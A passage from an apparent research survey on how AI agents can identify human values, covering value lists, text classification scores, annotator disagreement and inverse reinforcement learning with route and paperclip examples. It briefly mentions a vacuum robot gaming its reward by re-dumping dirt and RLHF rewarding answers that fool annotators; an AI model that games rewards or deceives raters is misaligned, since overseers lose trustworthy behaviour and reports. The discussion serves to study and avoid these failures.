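On this evidence, models are better suited to drafting a list than to approving it. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) similarly found that a model sped up the drafting of themes, but a coherent interpretation still depended on the researcher. For Súdwest-Fryslân, a model could read all 3,221 opinions and propose a long list with examples for each value, and a panel of residents could then merge, rename and add values. To find out whether the model helps, the municipality could have a second panel draw up a list from scratch, then ask other residents which list better covers their reasons.

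### What an agent does with the list

An agent can use the names on the finished list to ask questions, such as whether mental health matters more to someone than conformity during a lockdown, and to label the values it finds in what people write. It can also use them to explain itself, for instance by telling a resident that it recommended a plan because it had inferred that fairness mattered more to them than regional benefits. Clarity matters a great deal in questions and explanations, so the greater clarity of Schwartz's values is a practical advantage. An agent that speaks to residents about "distrust" or "planning for rainy days" will need to define those terms.

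An agent can use both kinds of list. In the energy opinions, general values such as universalism and self-direction each overlapped with several of the Axies values, although most of the overlaps were weak. A municipality could therefore ask residents about the local values and roughly match them to the general ones to compare its results with other towns'. Newer methods also make a list easier to change. The method in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) uses a language model to measure any value a user can name, whereas older programs counted words from a fixed dictionary.

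Lists, though, tend to stay in use after the project that produced them ends. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), which looks for ways to group citizens around shared value systems, starts from the five energy values in the Súdwest-Fryslân research, six years after the survey. Any town that used those five values would also be adopting the decision to drop the other thirteen. An agent could guard against this by letting people answer "none of these" and recording what they say instead. If many residents give the same unlisted reason, the list needs a new entry.

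## How well can people and programs recognise values in a text?

Once an agent has a list of values, it has to find them in what people write. Researchers usually treat this as a set of yes-or-no questions. An annotator or a program gets a text and a list of defined values, and labels each value 1 if the text appeals to it and 0 if it does not. A text can therefore have several values labelled 1, or none.

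It is often unclear which values a text expresses, because people seldom name them. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) paraphrases a sentence from a party manifesto which says that an apprenticeship should not close the door to university. Experts who labelled the sentence with Schwartz's nineteen values chose achievement and self-direction in action, though neither term appears in it. To infer achievement, which means success by the standards of one's society, a reader has to know that many people see a degree as a mark of success. Inferring self-direction requires noticing that barring apprentices from university would take a choice away from them. Another careful reader might add universalism, since the sentence could also be a plea for equal chances. A program that added it would lose marks because the experts did not choose it.

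### From word lists to language models

The earliest programs scored a text by how often it used words from a value dictionary, which lists words associated with each value. A well-known example is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, based on a theory that traces moral judgement to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Counting words takes little computation and is easy to check, but it would probably detect no values in the apprenticeship sentence. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, note that applied researchers still use dictionaries widely despite their poor precision.

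Researchers then turned to classifiers, programs that learn to label texts from large collections of examples labelled by people. For the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, 23 trained annotators labelled 33,686 tweets with the five foundations. ValueNet, one of thirteen datasets that *MoVa* (2025) draws on, contains 21,374 short scenarios, each labelled with one value. The ValueEval contests supplied arguments in 2023 and sentences from news articles and manifestos in 2024. An early study, *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017), reported a program that recognised care and harm in tweets about as well as a person with minimal training, though the person was clearly better at recognising tweets with no moral content.

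General-purpose language models can recognise values in a text without labelled examples. The user gives the model the text and definitions of the values, and asks which values apply. This is useful for an agent that advises one town, because collecting enough annotations to train a classifier may not be feasible for a debate as narrow as a Dutch municipality's energy policy (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, *Taking a SEAT*, 2025).

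### What the F1 score measures

The share of right answers is a poor measure of how well a program recognises values. The 2024 ValueEval test set has 14,569 sentences, and annotators marked humility in only 30 of them. A program that never marked humility would be right about it in 99.8% of the sentences but would miss all 30.

The F1 score ignores the sentences that a program correctly leaves unmarked. It combines precision, the share of the program's labels that are right, with recall, the share of the right labels that the program finds:

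F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 30 sentences in a text express humility, and a program marks 60 sentences as humble but is right about only 10. Its precision is 10/60, or 0.17, and its recall is 10/30, or 0.33, so its F1 score is 0.22. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a program can't score well by marking every sentence or by marking only one obvious case.

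Rare values tend to get low scores even when a program makes few mistakes. A program that found every sentence with a given value and wrongly marked only 1% of the others would give 30 right labels and about 145 wrong ones for humility, for an F1 of 0.29. For societal security, which annotators marked in 1,151 test sentences, it would give about 134 wrong labels, for an F1 of 0.94.

Most of the studies below report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for all the values. A rare value such as humility counts as much as a common one such as societal security, so low scores on a few rare values can lower the average considerably. Micro-F1 pools all the labels before calculating the score, which gives common values more influence.

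### Context, definitions and training

Programs might recognise values better if they were given more of the text or better explanations of the values. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested both ideas on data from the 2024 ValueEval contest, which contain 74,231 sentences from 2,648 news articles and manifestos. The documents came from nine languages, and the contest's organisers machine-translated the non-English ones into English. About half the sentences have no value label, and only 6% have more than one.

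The programs labelled one sentence at a time. Their input was the sentence alone, the sentence with up to two neighbours on each side, or the sentence with as much of the document as would fit. In half the tests, the input also included two short passages about values. These were the two whose embeddings were closest to the text, from a set of 58 definitions, guidelines and comparisons between similar values.

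Yeste and Rosso trained and tested two sizes of DeBERTa, using 44,758 labelled sentences for training. DeBERTa is an encoder, a fairly small language model that turns text into numbers for a classifier to use. The larger version has 0.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They also tested three general-purpose models, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large, which have 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters respectively. These had no training for the task and worked from instructions and a one-line definition of each value.

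| Macro-F1 | Sentence | Sentence, with passages | Neighbours | Neighbours, with passages | Document | Document, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base (trained) | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.301 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large (trained) | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
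| Mistral Large 123B | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.216 | 0.241 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

The smallest model did best, with a score of 0.314 when it had both the document and the passages. Adding the document raised the scores of both encoders but lowered those of all three general models, which had not learned which parts to ignore. Adding the passages raised every model's average score, by at most 0.03.

To find out why the passages helped, Yeste and Rosso replaced them with two chosen at random. The smaller DeBERTa, reading whole documents, scored 0.311 with random passages and 0.314 with relevant ones, so it seems to have gained mainly from repeatedly seeing explanations of the values during training. Random passages helped Gemma little, and it improved reliably only when the passages were relevant to the sentence.

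Giving a model relevant passages can also introduce errors. DeBERTa first labelled a minister's sentence that the country needed immigration to maintain its standard of living as caring for others. When it was also given the document and two passages about societal security, it correctly marked societal security. In the same document, a commissioner conceded that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. DeBERTa had correctly marked conformity to rules, but with the passages it added societal security, which was wrong by the annotators' standard.

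Scores also varied widely between values. The highest score from any model was 0.59 for protecting nature and 0.45 for societal security, but only 0.16 for self-direction in thought and 0.13 for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others. Rarity does not fully explain the two low scores, because annotators marked hedonism even less often and its best score was 0.34. A municipality could therefore put some trust in a program's count of comments about nature, but very little in its count of comments about independent thinking.

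The trained encoders had an advantage besides skill, because they could learn the annotators' habits. Curators had reviewed the labels and kept only the dominant values in each sentence, so a model that chose a sensible secondary value was marked wrong. A general model had no way to learn this. In a related experiment in *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), Qwen gave an average of 1.07 labels per sentence, compared with the annotators' 0.58. Yeste and Rosso did not give the general models any labelled examples, and they treat those models' scores as a lower bound.

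*Beyond Independent Labels* also tested whether Schwartz's circle of values could improve the labels. A program adjusted DeBERTa's output to favour neighbouring values and avoid opposite ones. For example, it removed the labels "dependability" and "concern for all people" from a sentence about dominance. The labels became more consistent with the theory, but the macro-F1 rose only from 0.293 to 0.294.

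### Combining models

A small trained model and a large general one can work together to recognise values. In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) first trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the arguments from the 2023 contest. Another model added a short explanation to each label. For example, one argument opposed human cloning because having many identical people running around would "cause issues", and the explanation linked this possible disorder to societal security. Zhu and colleagues also generated about 8,000 extra examples, partly because examples of some values were scarce.

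The trained model labels each new text five times. The program accepts values that appear in enough of the five labellings and rejects those that rarely appear. It sends the doubtful ones, on average about three of the twenty values, to GPT-4o with their definitions.

This combination reached an F1 of 0.69. The trained model alone reached 0.57, GPT-4o alone between 0.52 and 0.58 depending on the prompt, and the winner of the 2023 contest 0.56. The prompts were also much shorter, because they didn't have to include twenty definitions. The 0.69 isn't comparable with the 0.314 for news and manifestos, since the texts and categories differ. People who write arguments are trying to give reasons, which probably makes their values easier to find than those in a news report.

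### Results for newer models

Most of the general models in those experiments date from 2024. Skorski and Landowska tested how well three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, recognise the five moral foundations in tweets from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, Reddit comments and passages from news articles. Because annotators often disagreed, Skorski and Landowska used a statistical model to jointly estimate the most probable label for each text and the reliability of each annotator.

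The three models usually ranked among the best quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19% of the cases where a foundation was present, while people missed 53%. When a foundation was absent, the models wrongly marked it 16% of the time on average, compared with 10% for people. Some error rates were much higher. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 marked care in 36% of the tweets that did not express it, compared with 7% for people. The smaller GPT-5 mini, which Skorski and Landowska tested only on news, ranked near the middle of the annotators for authority, loyalty and sanctity.

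These results look far better than Yeste and Rosso's, but much of the difference could come from the scoring. Suppose a value appears in 5% of texts. A program that misses 19% of those texts and wrongly marks 16% of the others would have a recall of 0.81 but a precision of only about 0.21, because most texts don't contain the value. Its F1 would be about 0.33. By the same arithmetic, the average human annotator would score about 0.28.

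*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* tested 21 older and newer language models on its 1,000 short Russian texts. Each model gave its first, second and third choice from Schwartz's ten values. Across the 20 models that gave usable answers, the first choice matched the reference label 68% of the time, and one of the three choices matched it 89% of the time. Gemma-4-26B had the highest first-choice score, 86%, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 81%. Individual human annotators matched the reference labels 78% of the time. Two other language models had supplied those labels, and a text entered the test only if they agreed on it, so Gemma's higher score does not prove that it recognises values better than people do.

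None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. But annotators would still disagree with each other, which limits what any score can mean.

### Errors that do not cancel out

Random errors matter less when an agent combines many texts, since mistakes in one direction offset mistakes in the other. But *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* found that models often confused two values mainly in one direction. They labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They also tended to mislabel conformity as security, and tradition as conformity. In about half of all errors, the model chose a value next to the correct one in Schwartz's circle, twice as many as the models' general label preferences would produce.

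Closely related values can still lead to different policies. Suppose a resident writes that everyone should be able to afford heating. An agent that interprets this as benevolence might recommend a scheme for neighbours to help each other, even though the resident wanted the municipality to guarantee a basic service for all.

Across all the texts, the models' errors overstated openness to change by about five percentage points and understated conservation by three. The errors also differed between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mislabelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, and models from the same family made errors no more similar than those of unrelated models. A municipality would therefore need to check the particular model it planned to use.

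Counting values with a trained classifier raises a similar problem, because the classifier gives each value a probability and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a label. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso show that their classifier found 39% fewer values than the annotators at the usual threshold of 0.5, and 28% more at a threshold chosen to maximise macro-F1. They got within 1% by setting each value's threshold to reproduce the annotators' count on a separate sample.

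Comparisons could be wrong even when the total was correct. With those thresholds, differences between texts in different languages still shrank by about 40%. Annotators found stimulation more often in manifestos than in news, but an untrained model, Gemma-2-9B, gave the opposite result. A town comparing two villages this way would need annotated comments from each. In Yeste and Rosso's tests, about 20 annotated documents per group were enough to improve estimates of the clearest differences.

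### Who decides which label is right?

All these scores count human labels, or labels that people have checked, as correct. In the 2024 ValueEval data, the 66 annotators agreed only moderately before curators reviewed their work (0.486 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). Each language had its own team. The labels show at least one value in 86% of the Hebrew sentences but only 30% of the French and English ones. The texts may differ, but a gap this large suggests that the teams also differed on what counts as expressing a value.

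Annotators agreed even less about the reasons that residents gave in Súdwest-Fryslân. Dobrinoiu and colleagues asked five annotators to label 50 of these reasons using a list based on Schwartz's theory, and the kappa was 0.014, practically the level of chance. The sample is small, but the result fits the low agreement among the crowd workers who used Schwartz's list in the Axies experiments.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of such disagreement, *Whose Values?*. They collected posts from the X feeds of American users and asked 1,079 other Americans to rate 30 posts each. Raters first completed a short training exercise and passed a test, then scored how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values, from 0 to 6. Raters of a post that read "Not every disability is visible" agreed that it strongly expressed concern for all people and did not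 express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some saw a reminder to be humble about what we conclude from appearances, while others saw little or no humility in it.

To measure agreement, Epstein and colleagues calculated how similarly two raters ordered the nineteen values for the same post. This rank correlation is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship, and it averaged 0.20. Raters gave most values a score of 0, so two raters who each saw one faint value, but not the same one, got a slightly negative correlation. When both raters saw no values, the calculation left the pair out, although they agreed completely. The average therefore understates how much people agree, and it is more useful for comparing methods than for judging readers.

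Researchers differ on how to treat disagreement between annotators. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) treats much of it as error, and found that classifiers improved when the noisiest annotations were removed before training. This is sensible up to a point, because some annotators misread texts or click carelessly. Epstein and colleagues instead favour perspectivism, the view that different labels can reflect legitimate differences between readers.

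Two of their results support this view. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly raters held the value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post, possibly because they were projecting their own values onto what they read. Epstein and colleagues could also partly predict each rater's labels from that rater's answers about other posts, which would be impossible if the disagreement were pure carelessness.

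If readers project their own values onto a text, the choice of annotators can distort what an agent learns. A team that cares a lot about security might find that value more often in residents' comments than a team that doesn't, even if both follow the same instructions. Majority voting would not correct this, because the larger team's outlook would prevail.

### Predicting what one reader will see

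Epstein and colleagues used the differences between raters to build a personalised model. They first trained GPT-4o on 600 posts about which raters had largely agreed. Each rater also answered 25 calibration questions about how strongly a given post reflected a given value. The team chose questions that had distinguished especially well between readers in a pilot with 51 people. For each of the nineteen values, a program that averages many decision trees then combined GPT-4o's scores with the rater's 25 answers to predict that rater's score.

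| What the team compared with one rater's labels | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another rater | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on agreed labels | 0.294 |
| The personalised model | 0.334 |

Without extra training, GPT-4o predicted a rater's labels worse than a random other person did. After training on agreed labels, it did better than the average of the other raters, and personalisation brought a smaller further gain. The model adjusted humility, caring and dependability the most, the values on which raters had differed most from the consensus. The test used new posts, but the same raters had contributed other labels to the training data, so it remains uncertain how well 25 questions would work for someone new.

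A model can predict readers' average score well and still predict individual readers' scores poorly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that, on 4,503 of these posts, a language model's scores were closer to the consensus than a single annotator's, with a typical error of 1.45 points compared with 1.74. But the consensus score for humility in the disability post, for example, might be a middling one that hardly anyone gave.

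Dobrinoiu and colleagues tested whether a reader's other judgements about a text help predict which values that person sees in it. Five annotators marked the values, sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of each energy comment. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then predicted which values a particular annotator would see. Without information about the annotator, its average F1 was 0.22. When the prompt included the annotator's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic marks for the comment itself and nine similar ones, the score rose to 0.35. Adding only one of these four kinds of mark did not reliably improve the score. The study had only five annotators, so this is early evidence, but it suggests that a person's way of reading carries over from one judgement to another.

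### Predicting where readers will disagree

An agent may only need to know that a text is open to several readings. Some of the researchers behind Axies have also worked on this. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) give the example of an argument that a multi-party political system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator saw universalism in it, perhaps because more parties would give more people a say. Another saw achievement and personal security, perhaps because such a system might solve problems better.

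Homayounirad and colleagues compared two ways to predict when annotators would disagree about the values in an argument, using eight values and the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. The first method predicted each annotator's labels separately and looked for differences. The second trained a model directly on whether the annotators had disagreed. Separate predictions gave F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.36, worse than the 0.51 from random guessing. The direct method scored 0.70 with BERT, an older encoder, and 0.80 with a Llama model. Separate prediction probably did badly because any mistake about one annotator could create a false disagreement or hide a real one.

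The direct method flags a comment without explaining how the readings differ. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't tell a real difference of interpretation from an annotator's mistake. Some of what it learns may come from the wording. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models in the annotation*, found that a text's complexity and polarity (how positive or negative it is) were linked to variation in both people's labels and well-calibrated models' predictions.

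### The writer, the text and the reader

A value label can describe what the writer values, what the text conveys to most readers, or what one reader sees in it. Suppose a resident writes that the municipality should not leave wind power to big companies. The writer may mainly want the profits to stay in the area. Most readers might read the comment as a call for local self-determination. A reader who worries about power cuts might see a concern for a secure supply.

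An agent that acts for the resident needs to know what the writer values. An agent that summarises a public debate can use the values the text conveys to most people, and averaging several readers' judgements gives a reasonable estimate of those. An agent that chooses posts for someone's feed, or words a message to them, needs to predict which values that person will see in the text, and a personalised model is best suited to this.

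The datasets in this section record readers' judgements about what texts convey, so they provide only indirect evidence about the writers. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso warn that a label should not count as evidence that a person holds a value. Their warning applies most strongly to the texts they studied, because a party may appeal to nature to win votes and a journalist may be reporting someone else's opinion. Residents who explain their own choices are more likely to be stating their own values, though they may still leave out a reason that sounds selfish or give one they expect the council to like.

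An agent advising Súdwest-Fryslân should therefore treat a label as a guess about the resident and store it with the comment that prompted it. It could use a disagreement predictor to find the comments most open to interpretation, and start by asking the residents who wrote them what they meant.

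## How can an agent infer values from what people do?

People rarely write down the reasons for their everyday choices. But a commuter's usual route to work is evidence of whether they care more about saving time, saving fuel or having a relaxed drive, even if they never explain it. Most methods for using such evidence come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible.

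### States, actions, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning describes a drive to work as a series of states and actions. A state is the situation the driver is in, such as being on a particular stretch of road. An action is something the driver can do there, such as turning left at the next junction. A trajectory is the whole sequence, in this case a route. The same action can lead to different states, so the model assigns a probability to each possible next state. For example, a driver who speeds might reach the next junction early or encounter a police check.

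A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, either an action or a probability for each available action. It contains more information than a route because it also covers what the driver would do after a wrong turn or when starting from a friend's house.

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. For a driver who cares only about time, the reward for a stretch of road could be minus the number of minutes it takes. A route with stretches of four, six and five minutes has a total reward of −15, and a route with stretches of three and nine minutes has −12. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total, so this driver should take the twelve-minute route. Many models also multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1.

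A designer who knows the right reward function can use standard methods to find a good policy, but reward functions are hard to write. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that, for a self-driving car, a designer would have to list every relevant behaviour and decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

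### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that the observed behaviour would maximise. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents three algorithms for this. Two require the person's whole policy, while the third needs only a limited number of observed trajectories.

When the number of states is finite, Ng and Russell begin with a condition that any candidate reward function has to meet. Let *a*₁ be the action that the driver's policy chooses in each state, and let *a* be any alternative. *P*ₐ₁ and *P*ₐ are tables of the probabilities that these actions lead from each state to each other state, *R* lists the reward of every state, and *I* is the identity matrix. The driver's policy is optimal if, for every alternative *a* and in every state,

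(*P*ₐ₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

The term (*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R* is the total discounted reward the driver can expect from each state by following the policy. Multiplying it by the difference between the two tables compares the reward the driver can expect after the policy's action with the reward after the alternative. The condition therefore means that the driver could not do better by making one different turn and then returning to the policy.

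Many reward functions meet this condition. Suppose a driver always chooses a ring road, which takes 12 minutes and costs €3 in tolls, over a free main street, which takes 20 minutes. A reward of −1 per minute explains the choice, since the totals are −12 and −20. A reward of −1 per minute and −1 per euro also explains it, with totals of −15 and −20. So does a reward of zero for everything, because every policy is then optimal. To choose between candidates, Ng and Russell favour reward functions under which the person's action beats the next best one by the widest margin, with a limit on how large the rewards can be. They also prefer small rewards that are zero in most states. Of the three candidates, the one that counts only minutes has the widest margin. This is a sensible way to pick one answer, but it isn't evidence that the driver doesn't care about tolls.

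The algorithm for observed trajectories describes each state by features, such as speed or fuel use, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. It starts with a random policy and searches for the weights that make the person's trajectories outscore that policy by as much as possible. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies that the person's trajectories should outscore, and repeats the search.

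Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a program can learn from an expert's behaviour to perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may not recover that function. The result is therefore more useful for building a self-driving car than for learning what a driver values.

Ng and Russell assumed that people act optimally, but real drivers sometimes miss turnings. Later methods assume that people are only roughly rational, and model the probability of an action as growing exponentially with its expected total reward. A parameter, often written λ, sets how reliable the person is assumed to be. At λ = 0, the program treats every choice as random and learns nothing from it. When λ is very large, the program treats every choice as perfect, so a single missed turning can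 rule out the correct reward function.

### Learning from comparisons

Watching someone take their favourite option doesn't show how they rank the others. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always chooses *a* when *b* and *c* are also available. Any reward function that ranks *a* first fits this behaviour, however it ranks *b* and *c*. If *a* were unavailable, an agent would have to guess which of the other two the person prefers.

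One solution is to ask people to compare options two at a time. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each option *e* a score *A*(*e*) and predicts that a person will prefer *e* to *e*′ with probability

*p* = exp *A*(*e*) / [exp *A*(*e*) + exp *A*(*e*′)].

This is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both does not change *p*. If the scores are equal, *p* is 0.5. If *e* scores 0.3 more than *e*′, *p* is 0.57, and if it scores 3 more, *p* is 0.95.

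To learn the scores, a program starts with arbitrary ones and calculates *p* for every comparison that people have made. It then measures its error on each comparison as

−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*),

where *y* is 1 if the person preferred *e*, 0 if they preferred *e*′ and 0.5 if they had no preference. When a person preferred *e*, a prediction of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3. The program adjusts the scores to lower the average error, and repeats this many times. If the scores come from a neural network that reads each option's features, the program can also score options that nobody has compared.

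Developers train chat assistants on comparisons like these, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators sometimes prefer an unhelpful answer because it has fooled them, so this training can reward deception. The training also gives an assistant little reason to ask what the user wants, because annotators judge one answer at a time.

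### When the person knows that the agent is learning

In plain inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes a person without interacting with them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with this. First, the agent may adopt the person's goals as its own. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should bring the owner coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Second, watching someone do a task efficiently is often a poor way to learn it. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are and let it try, even if its first attempts are bad.

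"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game in which a person knows the reward function and a robot does not. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Both receive the same reward, determined by the person's reward function, so both benefit when the robot learns what the person wants, and the person has a reason to act in ways that make this easier to learn.

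Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, where θ is a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples. If the robot assumes that people always act this way, it concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can conclude that they care about both almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. When both players follow the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each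 whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so the robot would be wrong to treat this choice as a sign of exact indifference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned from demonstrations on a grid where some places were worth more than others. The efficient demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there, while the instructive one visited every valuable area. Across 500 random reward functions per condition, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations. It did best when it modelled the demonstrator as moderately reliable, with an intermediate value of λ.

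Laidlaw and colleagues scaled this idea up to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans the player is following. The assistant predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, then uses both predictions to plan its own actions. With a simulated player, it built about a quarter of the house and cut the player's building actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than without it. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate one. When the assistant built walls too high and a player broke off a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

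The assistant learned a goal, the design of one house, which would tell it nothing about whether the player cares about beauty or thrift.

### From rewards to named values

These methods usually learn rewards that are not tied to named values. A program might give a stretch of ring road a reward of −3.1 without recording how much of that comes from travel time and how much from traffic. An agent could use this reward to choose routes for the driver, but it could not explain its choices in terms of what the driver cares about. The driver also could not correct the agent by telling it that comfort should count for more.

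Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to solve this by starting from a finished list of values. Each value has an alignment function that scores every option on that value, and together these functions make up the grounding. A person's weights then combine each option's scores into one overall score. The paper uses "value system" for the resulting ranking of options, not for the weights.

The paper's example compares two routes on two values, efficiency and sustainability. One route is a short drive through a congested city centre. The other follows a highway and is slightly slower but uses much less fuel. The alignments are negative because they represent time and fuel used.

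| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6, and the highway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The driver takes the highway, even though the city route is better on efficiency, the value they weight more. The highway saves enough fuel to make up for being slightly slower. An agent that assumed people always choose the best option for their top value would wrongly conclude that this driver puts sustainability first.

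The weights mean little without the units. If alignment with sustainability were measured in fuel units twice as large, the two figures would be −1.0 and −0.6. With weights of 2 and 1, the city route would then win by −4.6 to −4.8. "Efficiency matters twice as much" therefore describes a person only together with a particular grounding.

An agent that watches this driver sees the choice and has to work backwards to the weights. Let *w* be efficiency's share of the total weight, so that sustainability has 1 − *w*. The highway is at least as good as the city route if

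−2.1*w* − 1.2(1 − *w*) ≥ −1.8*w* − 2.0(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to 0.8(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.3*w*, or *w* ≤ 8/11. The driver's real share is 2/3, which fits, but so does any other share from 0 to about 0.73. This one choice shows only that the driver does not care overwhelmingly about efficiency.

Another choice can narrow the range if it involves a different trade-off, but seeing the driver take the highway again under the same conditions would not. Suppose the driver later takes a road that scores 0.5 higher on efficiency and 0.5 lower on sustainability than the alternative. That choice means *w* is at least 0.5, which narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.73.

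### What the method assumes

The method's most basic assumption about people is that everyone in the group has roughly the same grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is reasonable in fields such as medicine, where people broadly agree on what respecting a patient's autonomy involves. They accept that it can fail elsewhere, especially in multicultural societies, and cite the two conflicting meanings of fairness among users of the uHelp app. If two people mean different things by a value, the program will treat that disagreement as a difference in how much they care about it.

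The method also assumes that people add up weighted alignments, and that no weight is negative. Under these assumptions, a driver may be indifferent to sustainability but cannot want to harm it, and enough time saved can always make up for extra fuel. The weights stay the same throughout a journey, so the method cannot represent a driver who normally puts efficiency first but switches to sustainability in densely populated streets. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning separate weights for different contexts. They are more reluctant to replace the weighted sum with a neural network, because a network would be much harder to interpret.

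Finally, the method assumes that people choose rationally according to their values, and that habits, needs and other goals only break ties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recognise that moral judgements often come from quick intuition. They hypothesise that the arithmetic can reproduce people's choices, not that people do it in their heads. The Minecraft experiments give some reason for doubt. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated players trained purely to maximise reward had completed about 96% of a house after five minutes, while real people had completed 42%. These simulated players also predicted people's individual actions poorly. Combining planning with imitation of recorded human play matched people's pace best.

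### Learning the grounding

The first of the method's two algorithms learns what each value means in practice. For a given value, such as sustainability, it needs many pairs of trajectories, each with a number *y* between 0 and 1 that expresses how well the first trajectory serves the value compared with the second. In the route example, the same logistic formula as before would give the city route a *y* of 0.57 against the highway on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability.

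A neural network gives each action in each state a reward for that value, based on features such as the length of a road or the intensity of a fire. The program adds up these rewards along each trajectory, uses the logistic formula to predict *y*, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It repeats this for batches of pairs, then moves on to the next value on the list.

The size of each difference matters because the program will later weigh the values against each other. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, show this with three options. Option A scores 1 on one value and 0 on another, and option B scores 0 and 1. Option C comes between them on both values, so its scores could be 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose a person likes A best and C least. If C scores 0.3 and 0.3, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce this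 ranking, with totals of 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C. If C scores 0.3 and 0.7, no weights can produce it, because any weights that put A above B also put C above B. Comparisons that record only which option is better on each value can't distinguish between these two sets of scores.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that exact values of *y* remove the problem if the network fits the data perfectly and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories. The learned totals then differ from the true ones only by a constant, which is the same for every trajectory and so doesn't change their ranking. If a value's reward is also a weighted sum of *p* features, *p* + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to learn it.

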